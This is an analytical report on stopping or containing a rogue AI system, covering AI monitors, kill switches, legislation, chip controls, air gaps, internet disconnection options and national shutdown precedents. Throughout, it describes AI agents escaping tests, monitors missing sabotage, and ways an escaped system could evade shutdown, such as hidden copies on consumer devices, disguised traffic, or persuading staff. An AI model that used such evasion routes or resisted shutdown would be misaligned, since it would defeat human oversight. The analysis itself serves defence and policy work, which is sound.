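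An AI monitor now follows the reasoning that OpenAI's agents write out as they work, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reports. This is a sensible default because staff pause the activity when they are unsure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

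According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If the 30-minute rule still applies, people could take up to 30 minutes to decide whether to give that order, so a faster system would hardly reduce the total delay. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. That would remove most of the delay, but false alarms would then stop work without anyone having checked them.

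Anthropic has concentrated on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, it described 40 simulated attacks that it had designed for the test and run past the monitor ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so it caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the 400 attempts. The evaluation group METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had patched by September.

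Firms that use other companies' models need their own way to stop them, and some vendors now sell one. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. It might have helped the firm in the leased data centre, but only after somebody noticed the problem, and it might not have blocked credentials that nobody had recorded.

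All these systems work inside one company's infrastructure and depend on the company being willing to use them. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies have little reason to use a switch, even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown would hurt their operations and competitive position. This is the best argument for giving someone outside the company the power to order a shutdown.

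### Government orders to developers

The United States has no law specifically for stopping AI systems, but it has used export controls to restrict access to them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls can limit who uses a model, but they are a poor way to stop one that is already running out of control.

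The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a dedicated power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, a day after OpenAI's chief executive admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would have to remain able to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them, while a country has three days to assess and report a possible health emergency to the WHO.

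The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include serious harm, defined as at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include cases where a system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. In this respect the bill is better than California's SB 53, under which a theft of model weights counts as an incident only if someone has been hurt.

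The order takes effect at once. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary then has five days to answer, but the order stays in force throughout. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It must preserve the model's weights and records for investigators, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

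These rules are good for a company that still controls its model, but they would do much less about the agent in leased space. The firm that deployed it probably earns far less than $500 million from it, so the bill would cover the developer but not the firm, and the developer could not carry out the order. Homeland Security could widen the definitions by regulation and would have to revisit them every year, but the bill has no provisions for ordering carriers or utilities to cut a system off. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. That is slightly unfair to this bill, which requires developers to build the means, but it holds for everyone else on the ladder.

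The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", although the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. A company could argue that the exclusion covers a model that escapes from a test. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a model on the open internet is no longer in one. Congress would do better to settle this in the text than during an emergency.

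Some critics think a kill switch would do more harm than good, as the title of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), suggests. One danger is that somebody could trigger the switch, by mistake or on purpose, while hospitals or power companies were relying on the model. The bill partly addresses this danger by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

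Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Hall reported that it was still in committee in mid-September, and there is no sign that it has moved since. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

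Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the law sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

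A market restriction is a strong threat against a company that wants European customers, and it may make the company more careful beforehand. But it stops only sales, so it seems unlikely to stop an escaped system, which can run without them. A model running in Virginia would keep running there, and so would a stolen copy in Frankfurt until somebody found it. Some lawyers also argue that a research exemption puts the tests behind the 2026 break-ins outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

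Britain has so far declined to legislate on AI. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, ministers can already have the regulator, Ofcom, suspend a communications provider's service to protect public safety or national security. Parliament wrote this power with telecoms companies in mind, and it would be an awkward way to stop one tenant's servers in a data centre.

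Burnham's order of priorities makes some sense, because a shutdown in Britain alone would achieve little against a system running in several countries. But international principles would not help British officials in an emergency if they had no legal means of carrying them out.

### The building, the cables and the power

When the developer will not or cannot shut a system down, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go through the courts. A US federal judge can act quickly, issuing a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

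Legal action against botnets, which are networks of infected computers under a criminal's control, is a loose precedent. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order against a spam botnet called Rustock, and US marshals helped it seize the controlling servers from hosting companies in seven American cities. The raids worked, but they followed months of investigation, and the servers stayed in place while lawyers prepared the case. Using the same approach against an AI system would also require someone to bring a claim and persuade a judge with evidence that, in the leased-space example, includes false logs.

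To disconnect a data centre from the network, a government would have to order every carrier and exchange point that serves it to cut the connection. Leaving any out could defeat the order, because routers look for another path as soon as one disappears. The best-known US federal power to do this dates from the Second World War. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No president has used it against the internet, and nobody knows whether courts would accept a runaway program as a threat of war.

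Cutting off the system's electricity would be no easier. Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can issue emergency orders after the president declares a grid security emergency. Congress created that power to keep the electricity supply reliable, so using it to cut off a single customer would be hard to justify. A utility could act voluntarily, but it would fear lawsuits just as the building's operator would.

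Even a valid order might achieve little at first, because data centres are built to keep running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In a well-documented case in Northern Virginia in July 2024, a fault on a transmission line made the voltage dip several times in quick succession, and about 60 data centres switched to their own power almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid, found that the grid had lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The sudden surplus of power endangered the grid.

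A typical data centre has batteries that carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators often have fuel for a day or two, and trucks can bring more. Police could block the trucks, and engineers could go in and switch off the generators. But if officials can get people into the building, they can also disconnect the servers without cutting power to the neighbours. Some AI data centres also generate their own electricity with gas turbines, which a utility cannot switch off.

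Cutting grid power is therefore useful mainly when the people inside refuse to let anyone in, and even then it may take days to work. Colgan and colleagues call it "at best a weak backstop", which seems right.

### Finding and stopping the chips

From the facility step onwards, officials need to know where the system is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists tracking the location of AI chips among the capabilities governments would need for a coordinated halt. A registry of chip sales and large data centres would be a start, but it could miss chips that are resold or smuggled.

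A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message that only this chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The check can confirm a chip's approximate region but not its building, and it does not work on a disconnected chip.

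Other designs would let the authorities stop the chips. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a version in which each chip stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute.

An isolated system normally keeps computing, but with Nitzberg's signal it would stop about a minute after losing its connection, so cutting the network would be enough to shut it down. A cable fault would have the same effect, and a fire like the one in Cairo could stop every AI chip in a country, including those in hospitals. A licence that lasts 30 days avoids this, but could let an escaped system keep running for up to that long. The licence server would also be an attractive target, both for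 an AI system trying to keep running and for a government trying to switch off another country's data centres.

Neither design exists at the necessary scale. The think tank considers current versions too weak to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and wants the countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate so that all such chips include the mechanism. Chips already in use would keep working without it for years.

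Chip tracking also becomes much less useful once a model has left the large data centres, because running it takes little hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. One server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run it. An inspector looking for warehouses full of chips would not notice one server in an office. Smaller models run on gaming computers, which nobody proposes to license.

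Compute tracking therefore works best in the early window that Gruetzemacher describes, before a system has set up spare copies. Later it can still limit how many copies run at once, but it cannot show that all of them have stopped.

### Keeping capable models off the internet from the start

Every later step has weaknesses, which is an argument for isolating dangerous models before anything goes wrong. Scientists made this case on 13 October 2026 in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which lists 420 signatories. They include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

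The letter asks organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to adopt strong containment immediately and to "initially default to airgapping", keeping the models disconnected from the internet. It also calls for an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving models access to the outside world. Organisations would have to report security incidents involving containment failures to this body, which would eventually make the incidents public.

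Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Reuters reports that he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The signatories largely allow for this view, writing that the incidents can be seen either as evidence for the importance of alignment or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security, and they ask for work on both. If LeCun is right, better sandboxes are the remedy, so his objection weakens predictions of extinction much more than it weakens the case for air gaps.

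A harder objection is that defenders need these models too. In August, an industry letter on OpenAI's website, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, argued that AI-enabled attacks would soon become far more widespread, and that defenders had limited time to use AI to fix old weaknesses first. In June, security leaders had objected to restrictions on Anthropic's models in *On transparent AI cyber protections*. They wrote that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of the leaders used other models, including open-source ones, every day. On this view, taking one company's model offline deprives its customers of a defensive tool, while attackers can still use other models.

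This argument is persuasive for finished models, since a hospital's security team gets little from a model it cannot reach. It is much weaker for models in training and testing, which do not yet protect anybody. The 2026 break-ins happened during those stages. The letter allows for this distinction, because it calls for air gaps only as an initial default, followed by standards for connected models.

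Testers can build an artificial network for a model without internet access to attack. This makes the test less realistic, and some testers may object that it cannot show what the model would do on a real network. Anthropic's testers had told their models that the surroundings were simulated, which would have been true if there had been a real air gap.

Air gaps also fail sometimes. The Stuxnet worm reached the control computers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. An AI system might persuade a member of staff to connect a cable. Disconnecting the system still removes its easiest way out and makes the remaining ones slower.

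OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. It reported in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. The open letter calls for everyone to do the same, but voluntary promises may not achieve this. Reuters notes that the White House accord, which six large AI and chip companies signed in September, has no formal enforcement mechanism. A developer that ignores the letter saves money and time, while some of the risk falls on other people's networks, including those in other countries.

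## Cutting network connections around the world

An order from one government cannot stop copies of an AI system running in other countries. If there are many copies and nobody can find them all, states might try to cut the networks that connect them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice.

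The RAND paper assumes an extreme case in which an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and a catastrophe is likely and imminent. Vermeer told Vox that in discussions of such cases, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking through their effects.

Operators could cut connections at three points: the routes that the largest carriers announce, the root of DNS, and the buildings where cables and networks meet. In principle, they could use all three at once. Many of Vermeer's objections are about how hard it is to get foreign companies to act on an American order. An isolation protocol would make this somewhat easier, because governments and operators would have agreed on their parts beforehand, but it would not change the engineering.

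### Withdrawing the largest carriers' routes

The largest carriers, called Tier 1 networks, can each reach the whole internet without paying another network to carry their traffic. Vermeer expects that almost the entire internet would become unreachable if all of them withdrew their BGP routes at nearly the same time.

*Shaping the Internet* (2018), a study of exchange points, estimates that Tier 1 networks' own addresses make up only about 10 per cent of announced addresses, but that these networks reach about 99 per cent directly or through their customers. To cut connections, they would therefore have to stop passing on their customers' routes as well as withdraw their own. A complete cut would also require every other autonomous system to withdraw its routes. Vermeer puts the number of these systems at about 200,000, although just under 80,000 were in use according to the routing count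 from December 2026.

Routers pass withdrawals on automatically, so the cut would probably take effect within minutes once the carriers acted. Getting all the carriers to act would take much longer. Nobody publishes an official list of Tier 1 networks, and Vermeer thinks most of them are outside the United States. *Peering market at a glance* (Luciani and Souter, 2026) mentions Deutsche Telekom, Telecom Italia and Telefónica among the European companies that are Tier 1 networks or own one. If only the American carriers took part, the United States might cut itself off while the rest of the internet kept working. Other networks' monitoring systems might also treat a sudden mass withdrawal as a fault and automatically reverse it.

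This method would work only if the US government gained control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks at once and the networks could stop routing traffic quickly. The AI system would also have to be unable to find fast routes through smaller networks. Vermeer doubts this last assumption most, because a very capable system might set up new routes through machines it controls.

The assumption is doubtful even if the system has no such skill. Arnold, He and colleagues (2020), in *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, modelled how much of the internet Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft could reach without the Tier 1 carriers or the next rank of carriers below them. They traced routes from inside each company's cloud and found many direct connections missing from public routing data. Google, for example, had 7,757 neighbouring networks, while the public data showed 818. Each company could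 reach at least 76 per cent of all networks, and the share would be higher if the Tier 1 carriers alone stopped working.

Thousands of smaller networks also have some independence from the large carriers. *Unpacking a flattened Internet* (Arnold, 2020) counted 8,374 networks that could each reach at least 1,000 others without them. These figures are six years old, but the cloud companies have hardly become more dependent on carriers since.

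Many ordinary users have no such alternative. According to *No Easy Way Out*, a study of internet providers that rely on a single carrier, Italy's largest provider had an outage of nearly five hours in 2023 because of a fault at the only network connecting it to the rest of the internet. A cut by the Tier 1 carriers could therefore take millions of homes offline while the big data centres, where a large AI system is most likely to be running, could still reach each other. An agreement to cut connections would need the cloud companies at least as much as the carriers. There are fewer cloud companies than carriers, and the four in the study are all American, but Chinese cloud companies would need an order from Beijing.

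### Shutting down the DNS root

The DNS root looks easier to control. Nine of its 12 operators are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly to Washington. Three of the American operators are government bodies: a NASA research centre, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Army Research Lab, according to Robtex's *DNS Root Servers*. Vermeer thinks this may make the root the more tractable option. But all 12 operators would have to act against their own policy of answering everyone, and each would have to make the change on all its servers around the world.

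The effect would also be slow. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. This may be too early, because the operators' *FAQ* gives two days as the limit for stored answers. If resolvers had last refreshed the address for .com at random times, only about half would have lost it after 24 hours. Some resolver software also keeps using expired answers when it cannot get new ones. Networks can download a complete copy of the root's records from seven of the 13 root servers, and a network with a copy can keep answering its users' queries.

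Throughout this time the machines, cables and routes would keep working. The method therefore assumes that the US government can get all 12 operators to act, that local copies of the root's records are not enough to replace it, and that the AI system depends on domain names.

A capable system could save the IP addresses it needs before a DNS root shutdown. Vermeer points out that DNS exists because people remember names better than numbers. The people trying to organise a response would probably suffer more from losing it than the system would. A root shutdown is the easiest of the three cuts to arrange, but it is probably the worst option under the earlier rule for when a cut is justified, because it would do a great deal of harm and avert very little of the loss.

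### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Physical disconnection does not depend on which protocols the system uses, but there is far more to disconnect. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 and more than 1,500 exchange points. The Internet Society (2025), the source of the higher count, has since changed its method, which lowered the total. Finch (2025), in *Internet Society Pulse*, reports 1,102, 1,205 or 1,256, depending on the database. Vermeer's figure of more than 600 submarine cables, which included planned ones, is also out of date. As of September 2026 there were 607 in service and another 102 planned, according to Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*

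The companies that run these buildings and landing stations would have to send thousands of people to unplug equipment at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree. A prepared site could probably disconnect within hours, but Vermeer thinks it is physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Disconnecting might become easier if engineers rebuilt the infrastructure with a fast way to do it.

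Operators should switch equipment off at the landing station and leave the cable intact, because a damaged cable can be out of service for weeks. Two cables that failed in November 2024 were each out for ten days, and another that failed in January 2025 was out for more than a month (Strachan, 2025, *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*).

Cutting connections between continents would take less work than cutting them worldwide. Only 14 cable systems in service cross the Atlantic, according to Burdette, and TeleGeography counts 96 active cables landing in the United States. But traffic between America and Europe could still travel through Asia unless operators there also disconnected. Copies of the AI system could also still communicate freely within each continent.

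### What closing the busiest exchanges would do

Since a complete disconnection is infeasible, Vermeer also considers a partial one. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt "a significant majority of Internet traffic". The exchanges would include ones in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia.

This estimate looks too high. Vermeer supports it with a 2016 claim that 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. In *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, Stronge, chief research officer at TeleGeography, calls the 70 per cent figure a myth. Cardinal News (2025) reports Stronge's finding that only 23 per cent of international internet capacity connects to the United States. That figure leaves out traffic within countries, so it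 can't establish Loudoun County's true share, but it makes 70 per cent very unlikely.

Most traffic may not pass through the public exchanges. Luciani and Souter, who both work with the Italian exchange Namex, write that private links between members carry far more traffic than the public exchange does, both at Namex and at LINX in London. A private link connects two companies directly, often in the same building as the exchange, and keeps working if the exchange operator turns off its own equipment. Closing the whole building would cut these links too, and would come closer to what Vermeer describes, but it would also disconnect every other tenant.

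Traffic can also move elsewhere. *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* (Aben, 2023) lists outages at the Amsterdam exchange in 2015 and 2023, at Frankfurt's DE-CIX in 2018 and at LINX in 2021, none of which stopped the internet. In *SPARC*, Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) tested this by withdrawing the routes to experimental sites and watching where traffic from about 405,000 addresses went. Most of it moved to nearby sites, although some travelled thousands of kilometres.

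Larger failures do more damage, and over a wider area. When Spain and Portugal lost mains power in April 2025, data centres switched to their backup supplies, but traffic at four major exchanges still fell by 33 to 70 per cent. Shreedhar and colleagues note that the disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola.

None of these cases resembles the simultaneous closure of 20 exchanges. The remaining routes might be too congested to use, in which case Vermeer's estimate could turn out to be about right for the first few hours. After the Baltic cable failures of November 2024, RIPE Labs found longer delays on 20 to 30 per cent of the paths it tested and no loss of data. But its researchers admitted that they were "blind on what would happen" if more links failed, according to Slashdot's *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* (2024)

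### Satellites and private networks

Even if every exchange point and submarine cable went offline, satellites would still connect some places. SpaceX's Starlink satellites can pass traffic to each other by laser, so a terminal in a disconnected country can reach a ground station in another. Only a few companies run large satellite networks. Governments could order them to stop, but officials would hesitate because they might need the same satellites to coordinate their response.

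Private networks are a bigger gap. By 2020, the large cloud companies together owned or leased about half of the world's undersea fibre capacity, according to Arnold and colleagues. They use it to connect their own data centres. If an AI system copies itself from a company's data centre in Virginia to another in Frankfurt, the data may never leave that company's network or pass through a public exchange. In that case, withdrawing public routes would not affect the transfer.

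Only the company can stop such a transfer, by separating its own regions from one another. This option gets oddly little attention, given that it needs a decision from one company rather than cooperation among thousands of networks. It would do little against copies on office servers or home computers.

### Slowing traffic and stopping it

Cutting most of the internet's capacity would hurt people immediately, because video calls and online software would stop working. It might affect an AI system much less, depending on what the system was sending.

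Copying the 500-gigabyte model from the earlier example over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes just under seven minutes. If a shutdown removes 99 per cent of the capacity, the same copy takes about 11 hours, which gives defenders a chance to notice the transfer. But a written instruction of 2,000 characters is only about 16,000 bits. Sending it over the reduced connection would still take less than a thousandth of a second, not counting the time the signal spends travelling.

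A partial shutdown can slow the spread of new copies of an AI system a hundredfold but barely affect copies that are already running and coordinating. To stop the coordination, operators would have to close nearly every network path, including slow ones that carry almost no traffic today.

Copies of the AI system would remain whichever method operators used to cut connections, and Vermeer stresses that people would then have to coordinate their removal without the internet. Gruetzemacher describes a particularly hard case, in which a system has hidden pieces of itself on many consumer devices. A small program on those devices monitors the news for signs that restrictions are ending, then reassembles the system. If states reconnected before finding the pieces, they would face the same system again.

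### Electromagnetic pulses and AI hunters

Vermeer also considers attacking the system by detonating nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how much damage it would do to computers inside buildings, since walls weaken the pulse. Covering just a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take around 150 detonations. These could also wreck the power grids people would need to keep fighting the system, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If officials know which data centres to target, they would do better to cut the power.

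The other way is to use AI against the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" system would search for its copies and delete them. Vermeer also describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Vermeer thinks these tools are somewhat more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter could use whole data centres, while its target would have to steal computing power. However, the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue system to defeat it, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. Vermeer treats a kill switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the rogue system might exploit it. Without one, states could have to remove a second self-copying program.

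These tools are also hard to combine with isolation, because a hunter needs a connection to the machines it searches. Vermeer suggests deploying the hunters first and shutting down the internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher would isolate first and use hunters to clean up later, because they cannot quickly cut a system off from the infrastructure it needs. Isolating first seems better if the system is spreading fast, but someone would then have to install a hunter separately in each disconnected part of the network.

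### Whether partial disruption is enough

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a system, even if it kept spreading. This is a good reason not to give up on network cuts just because they cannot be total. But Gruetzemacher also writes that ending an incident decisively requires stopping the system from spreading both locally and globally. By that standard, a partial shutdown would not contain the system, and its value would depend on what people can do with the time it gains.

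A hypothetical example helps compare the two positions. Suppose 1,000 copies of the system are running. Each day it adds new copies equal to 50 per cent of the total, and defenders remove 20 per cent. The total grows by 30 per cent a day and reaches about 13,800 after ten days. If a partial shutdown reduces the new copies to 10 per cent a day and defenders still remove 20 per cent, the total instead falls to about 350 over the same ten days.

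But defenders use the same networks to search for copies and to tell data centres what to delete. If the shutdown also reduces their removals to 5 per cent a day, the number of copies still rises to about 1,600, though much more slowly than before. Partial disruption is enough only if defenders then remove copies faster than new ones are made.

Which outcome is more likely depends largely on the kind of system. A very large model that needs hundreds of connected chips can run in relatively few places and is slow to copy over a damaged network. Gruetzemacher's argument is strongest for such a model, particularly in the first hours after an escape, when it has no spare copies. Vermeer's doubts are better founded for a swarm of small models on ordinary computers. These models take little time to copy and can coordinate over slow links, and closing 20 exchanges would leave most of them running.

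Researchers could settle part of the disagreement without disconnecting anyone. They could take a map of the internet like the one Arnold and colleagues built, delete the networks that would take part in a shutdown, and calculate what the remaining networks could still reach. They could check the results with small planned withdrawals, like those of Shreedhar and colleagues. This would show how many carriers and cloud companies must join an agreement for a partial cut to make much difference.

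Governments can also strengthen the defenders in advance. If each large data centre already has the tools and authority to find and delete copies of the AI, its staff can keep working after the connections go down. Vermeer likewise concludes that planning with partners before a crisis would make quick local and national responses possible, and that these would be more promising than one country trying to shut down the internet alone.

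## What national internet shutdowns and separable networks show

Nobody has shut down the whole internet, but several governments have cut their own countries off from it, and network operators tried something similar on a small scale as early as 1988. These cases show how quickly a cut can take effect, how much traffic still gets through and roughly what it costs. They are weaker evidence about containing software, because most of the governments were trying to control people.

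### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself, onto the internet. The network then connected just over 60,000 computers, and the worm caused thousands of them to shut down, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The worm copied itself to the same machines so often that they could do little else, though it did not destroy files.

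Some organisations disconnected themselves to avoid infection by the Morris worm. The US Department of Defense unplugged its internet gateways, according to Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, and some institutions stayed offline for as long as a week. Each organisation cut only its own connection, so none needed anyone else's permission.

By the evening of the next day, programmers at Purdue University and Berkeley had found ways to stop the worm. They published the fixes on mailing lists and discussion groups, which the disconnected sites had trouble reaching. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program the worm exploited, recalled that disconnecting had broken the main channel of communication and slowed recovery.

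The worm was also easy to defend against because it never changed, so one set of repairs worked everywhere. Defenders facing an AI system that adapts might need to send out new instructions every few hours, and losing the network would then hurt them much more.

### Egypt in 2011

Protests began in Egypt around 25 January 2011, and the government soon ordered internet providers to shut down. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) uses several sets of network data to reconstruct the outage that followed.

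The providers withdrew their BGP routes. Starting at 22:12 GMT on 27 January, about 2,500 of the 2,928 visible blocks of Egyptian addresses disappeared from the global routing table within 20 minutes, according to Lantern's summary of the study. Lantern is a catalogue of censorship research. By 23:30 only 176 blocks were left. The shutdown lasted five and a half days. When it ended on 2 February, more than 2,500 blocks came back in under half an hour.

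Egypt could act this fast because all its undersea fibre connections ended at the Ramses exchange in Cairo, which the state telecoms company controlled. The same building caught fire in 2025. According to Lantern's summary, Dainotti and colleagues concluded that the small number of state-controlled parties made the shutdown possible, and that it required no new technology.

Egypt's government exempted 83 blocks of addresses from the shutdown until the evening of 31 January, including those of the stock exchange and two national banks. During the shutdown, only 1 per cent of test messages to Egyptian addresses got a reply, compared with 16 to 17 per cent on normal days.

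The cut also blocked incoming traffic more effectively than outgoing traffic. According to Lantern, some Egyptian computers infected with a worm kept sending traffic abroad after their routes were withdrawn, because nobody was filtering packets. Withdrawing a route removes the directions for reaching a network, but it does not stop that network from sending. An AI system in the same position could still send data or instructions to a copy abroad, though it could not receive an answer. To isolate it properly, operators would have to block outgoing packets as well.

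### China's gateways

State-owned carriers run the few gateways that handle most of China's international traffic. Filtering equipment, known collectively as the Great Firewall, gives false answers to DNS queries for banned sites, drops packets to banned addresses, and sends forged messages that break connections. The government allows most other traffic because Chinese companies and universities need it.

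The authorities have also made much broader cuts. After riots in Urumqi in July 2009, they cut the Xinjiang region, home to about 20 million people, off from most of the internet for around ten months. On 20 August 2025, the firewall broke connections between China and the rest of the world on port 443, the channel that nearly all secure websites use. The disruption lasted 74 minutes, according to GFW Report, a project that monitors the firewall. It's unclear whether it was a test or a mistake. It began after midnight in Beijing, which probably limited the economic damage, and didn't affect traffic on other ports.

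China can block most of the foreign web quickly without withdrawing any routes. But people routinely get around its filters with virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere. VPNs that work in China disguise this traffic as something else, according to Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. A capable AI system could presumably disguise its traffic in the same way, so China's everyday selective filtering would be a poor way to contain one.

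### Russia's lists of permitted sites

Russia's internet was harder to control than Egypt's or China's because it had thousands of independently run networks (autonomous systems) and many private links across its borders. Its "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, therefore requires providers to install state-controlled filtering equipment in their networks. It also provides for a national DNS and regular exercises, and lets the regulator, Roskomnadzor, take central control of traffic in an emergency.

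The Russian government declared its first exercise a success in December 2019 but did not publish measurements. In a test in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services for about a day. There is still no public evidence that the whole country could disconnect and keep working normally.

Since 2025 the Russian authorities have focused their shutdowns on mobile internet, which carries 50 to 70 per cent of the country's data, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026). They presented the shutdowns as a defence against drones. When mobile internet is off, phones can still reach a "white list" of approved services, such as the Yandex search engine, the Ozon marketplace and the government services portal.

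In March 2026 the shutdowns reached central Moscow and lasted nearly three weeks. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that a source in the digital ministry described them as a test of blocking everything not on the approved list. Couriers stopped work, and bank terminals failed in cafes and shops, according to *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026). Zair-Bek, a human rights activist, thinks the Kremlin is saving full use of the lists for a threat to its survival.

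A monitoring project owned by the VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 internet disruptions in 36 Russian regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, according to Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026). Some lasted a few hours and others two or three days. Amnezia has a commercial interest in the subject, but its findings are consistent with other data. Mobile internet traffic fell across Russia in the first half of 2026, and by 40 per cent in some regions, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026).

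Wired connections often stay up during these disruptions, so many people can still get online at home. An AI system in an office or data centre could do the same. People have also found unusual workarounds. One man in the Vologda region told Pedler that he had communicated with his mother by changing the name of his Wi-Fi network.

The list had grown to more than 900 services by November 2026. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, warned that it was close to its limit because mobile operators' equipment could not handle an endless list, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). Isolating a country while exempting every service that people depend on may therefore be hard, since a modern economy probably needs far more than 900.

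In August the ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites into separate blocks of addresses that VPNs and banned sites could not share, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). Operators could then carry out future shutdowns more precisely by allowing traffic only to those blocks.

Russia's restriction of mobile internet to a whitelist of services began as an emergency measure and has become routine. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (bne IntelliNews), found border regions almost entirely cut off. The ministry publishes no single list, and what a phone can reach varies by operator and region. To be whitelisted, a service must generally keep its servers in Russia, according to the article.

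### Iran's domestic network

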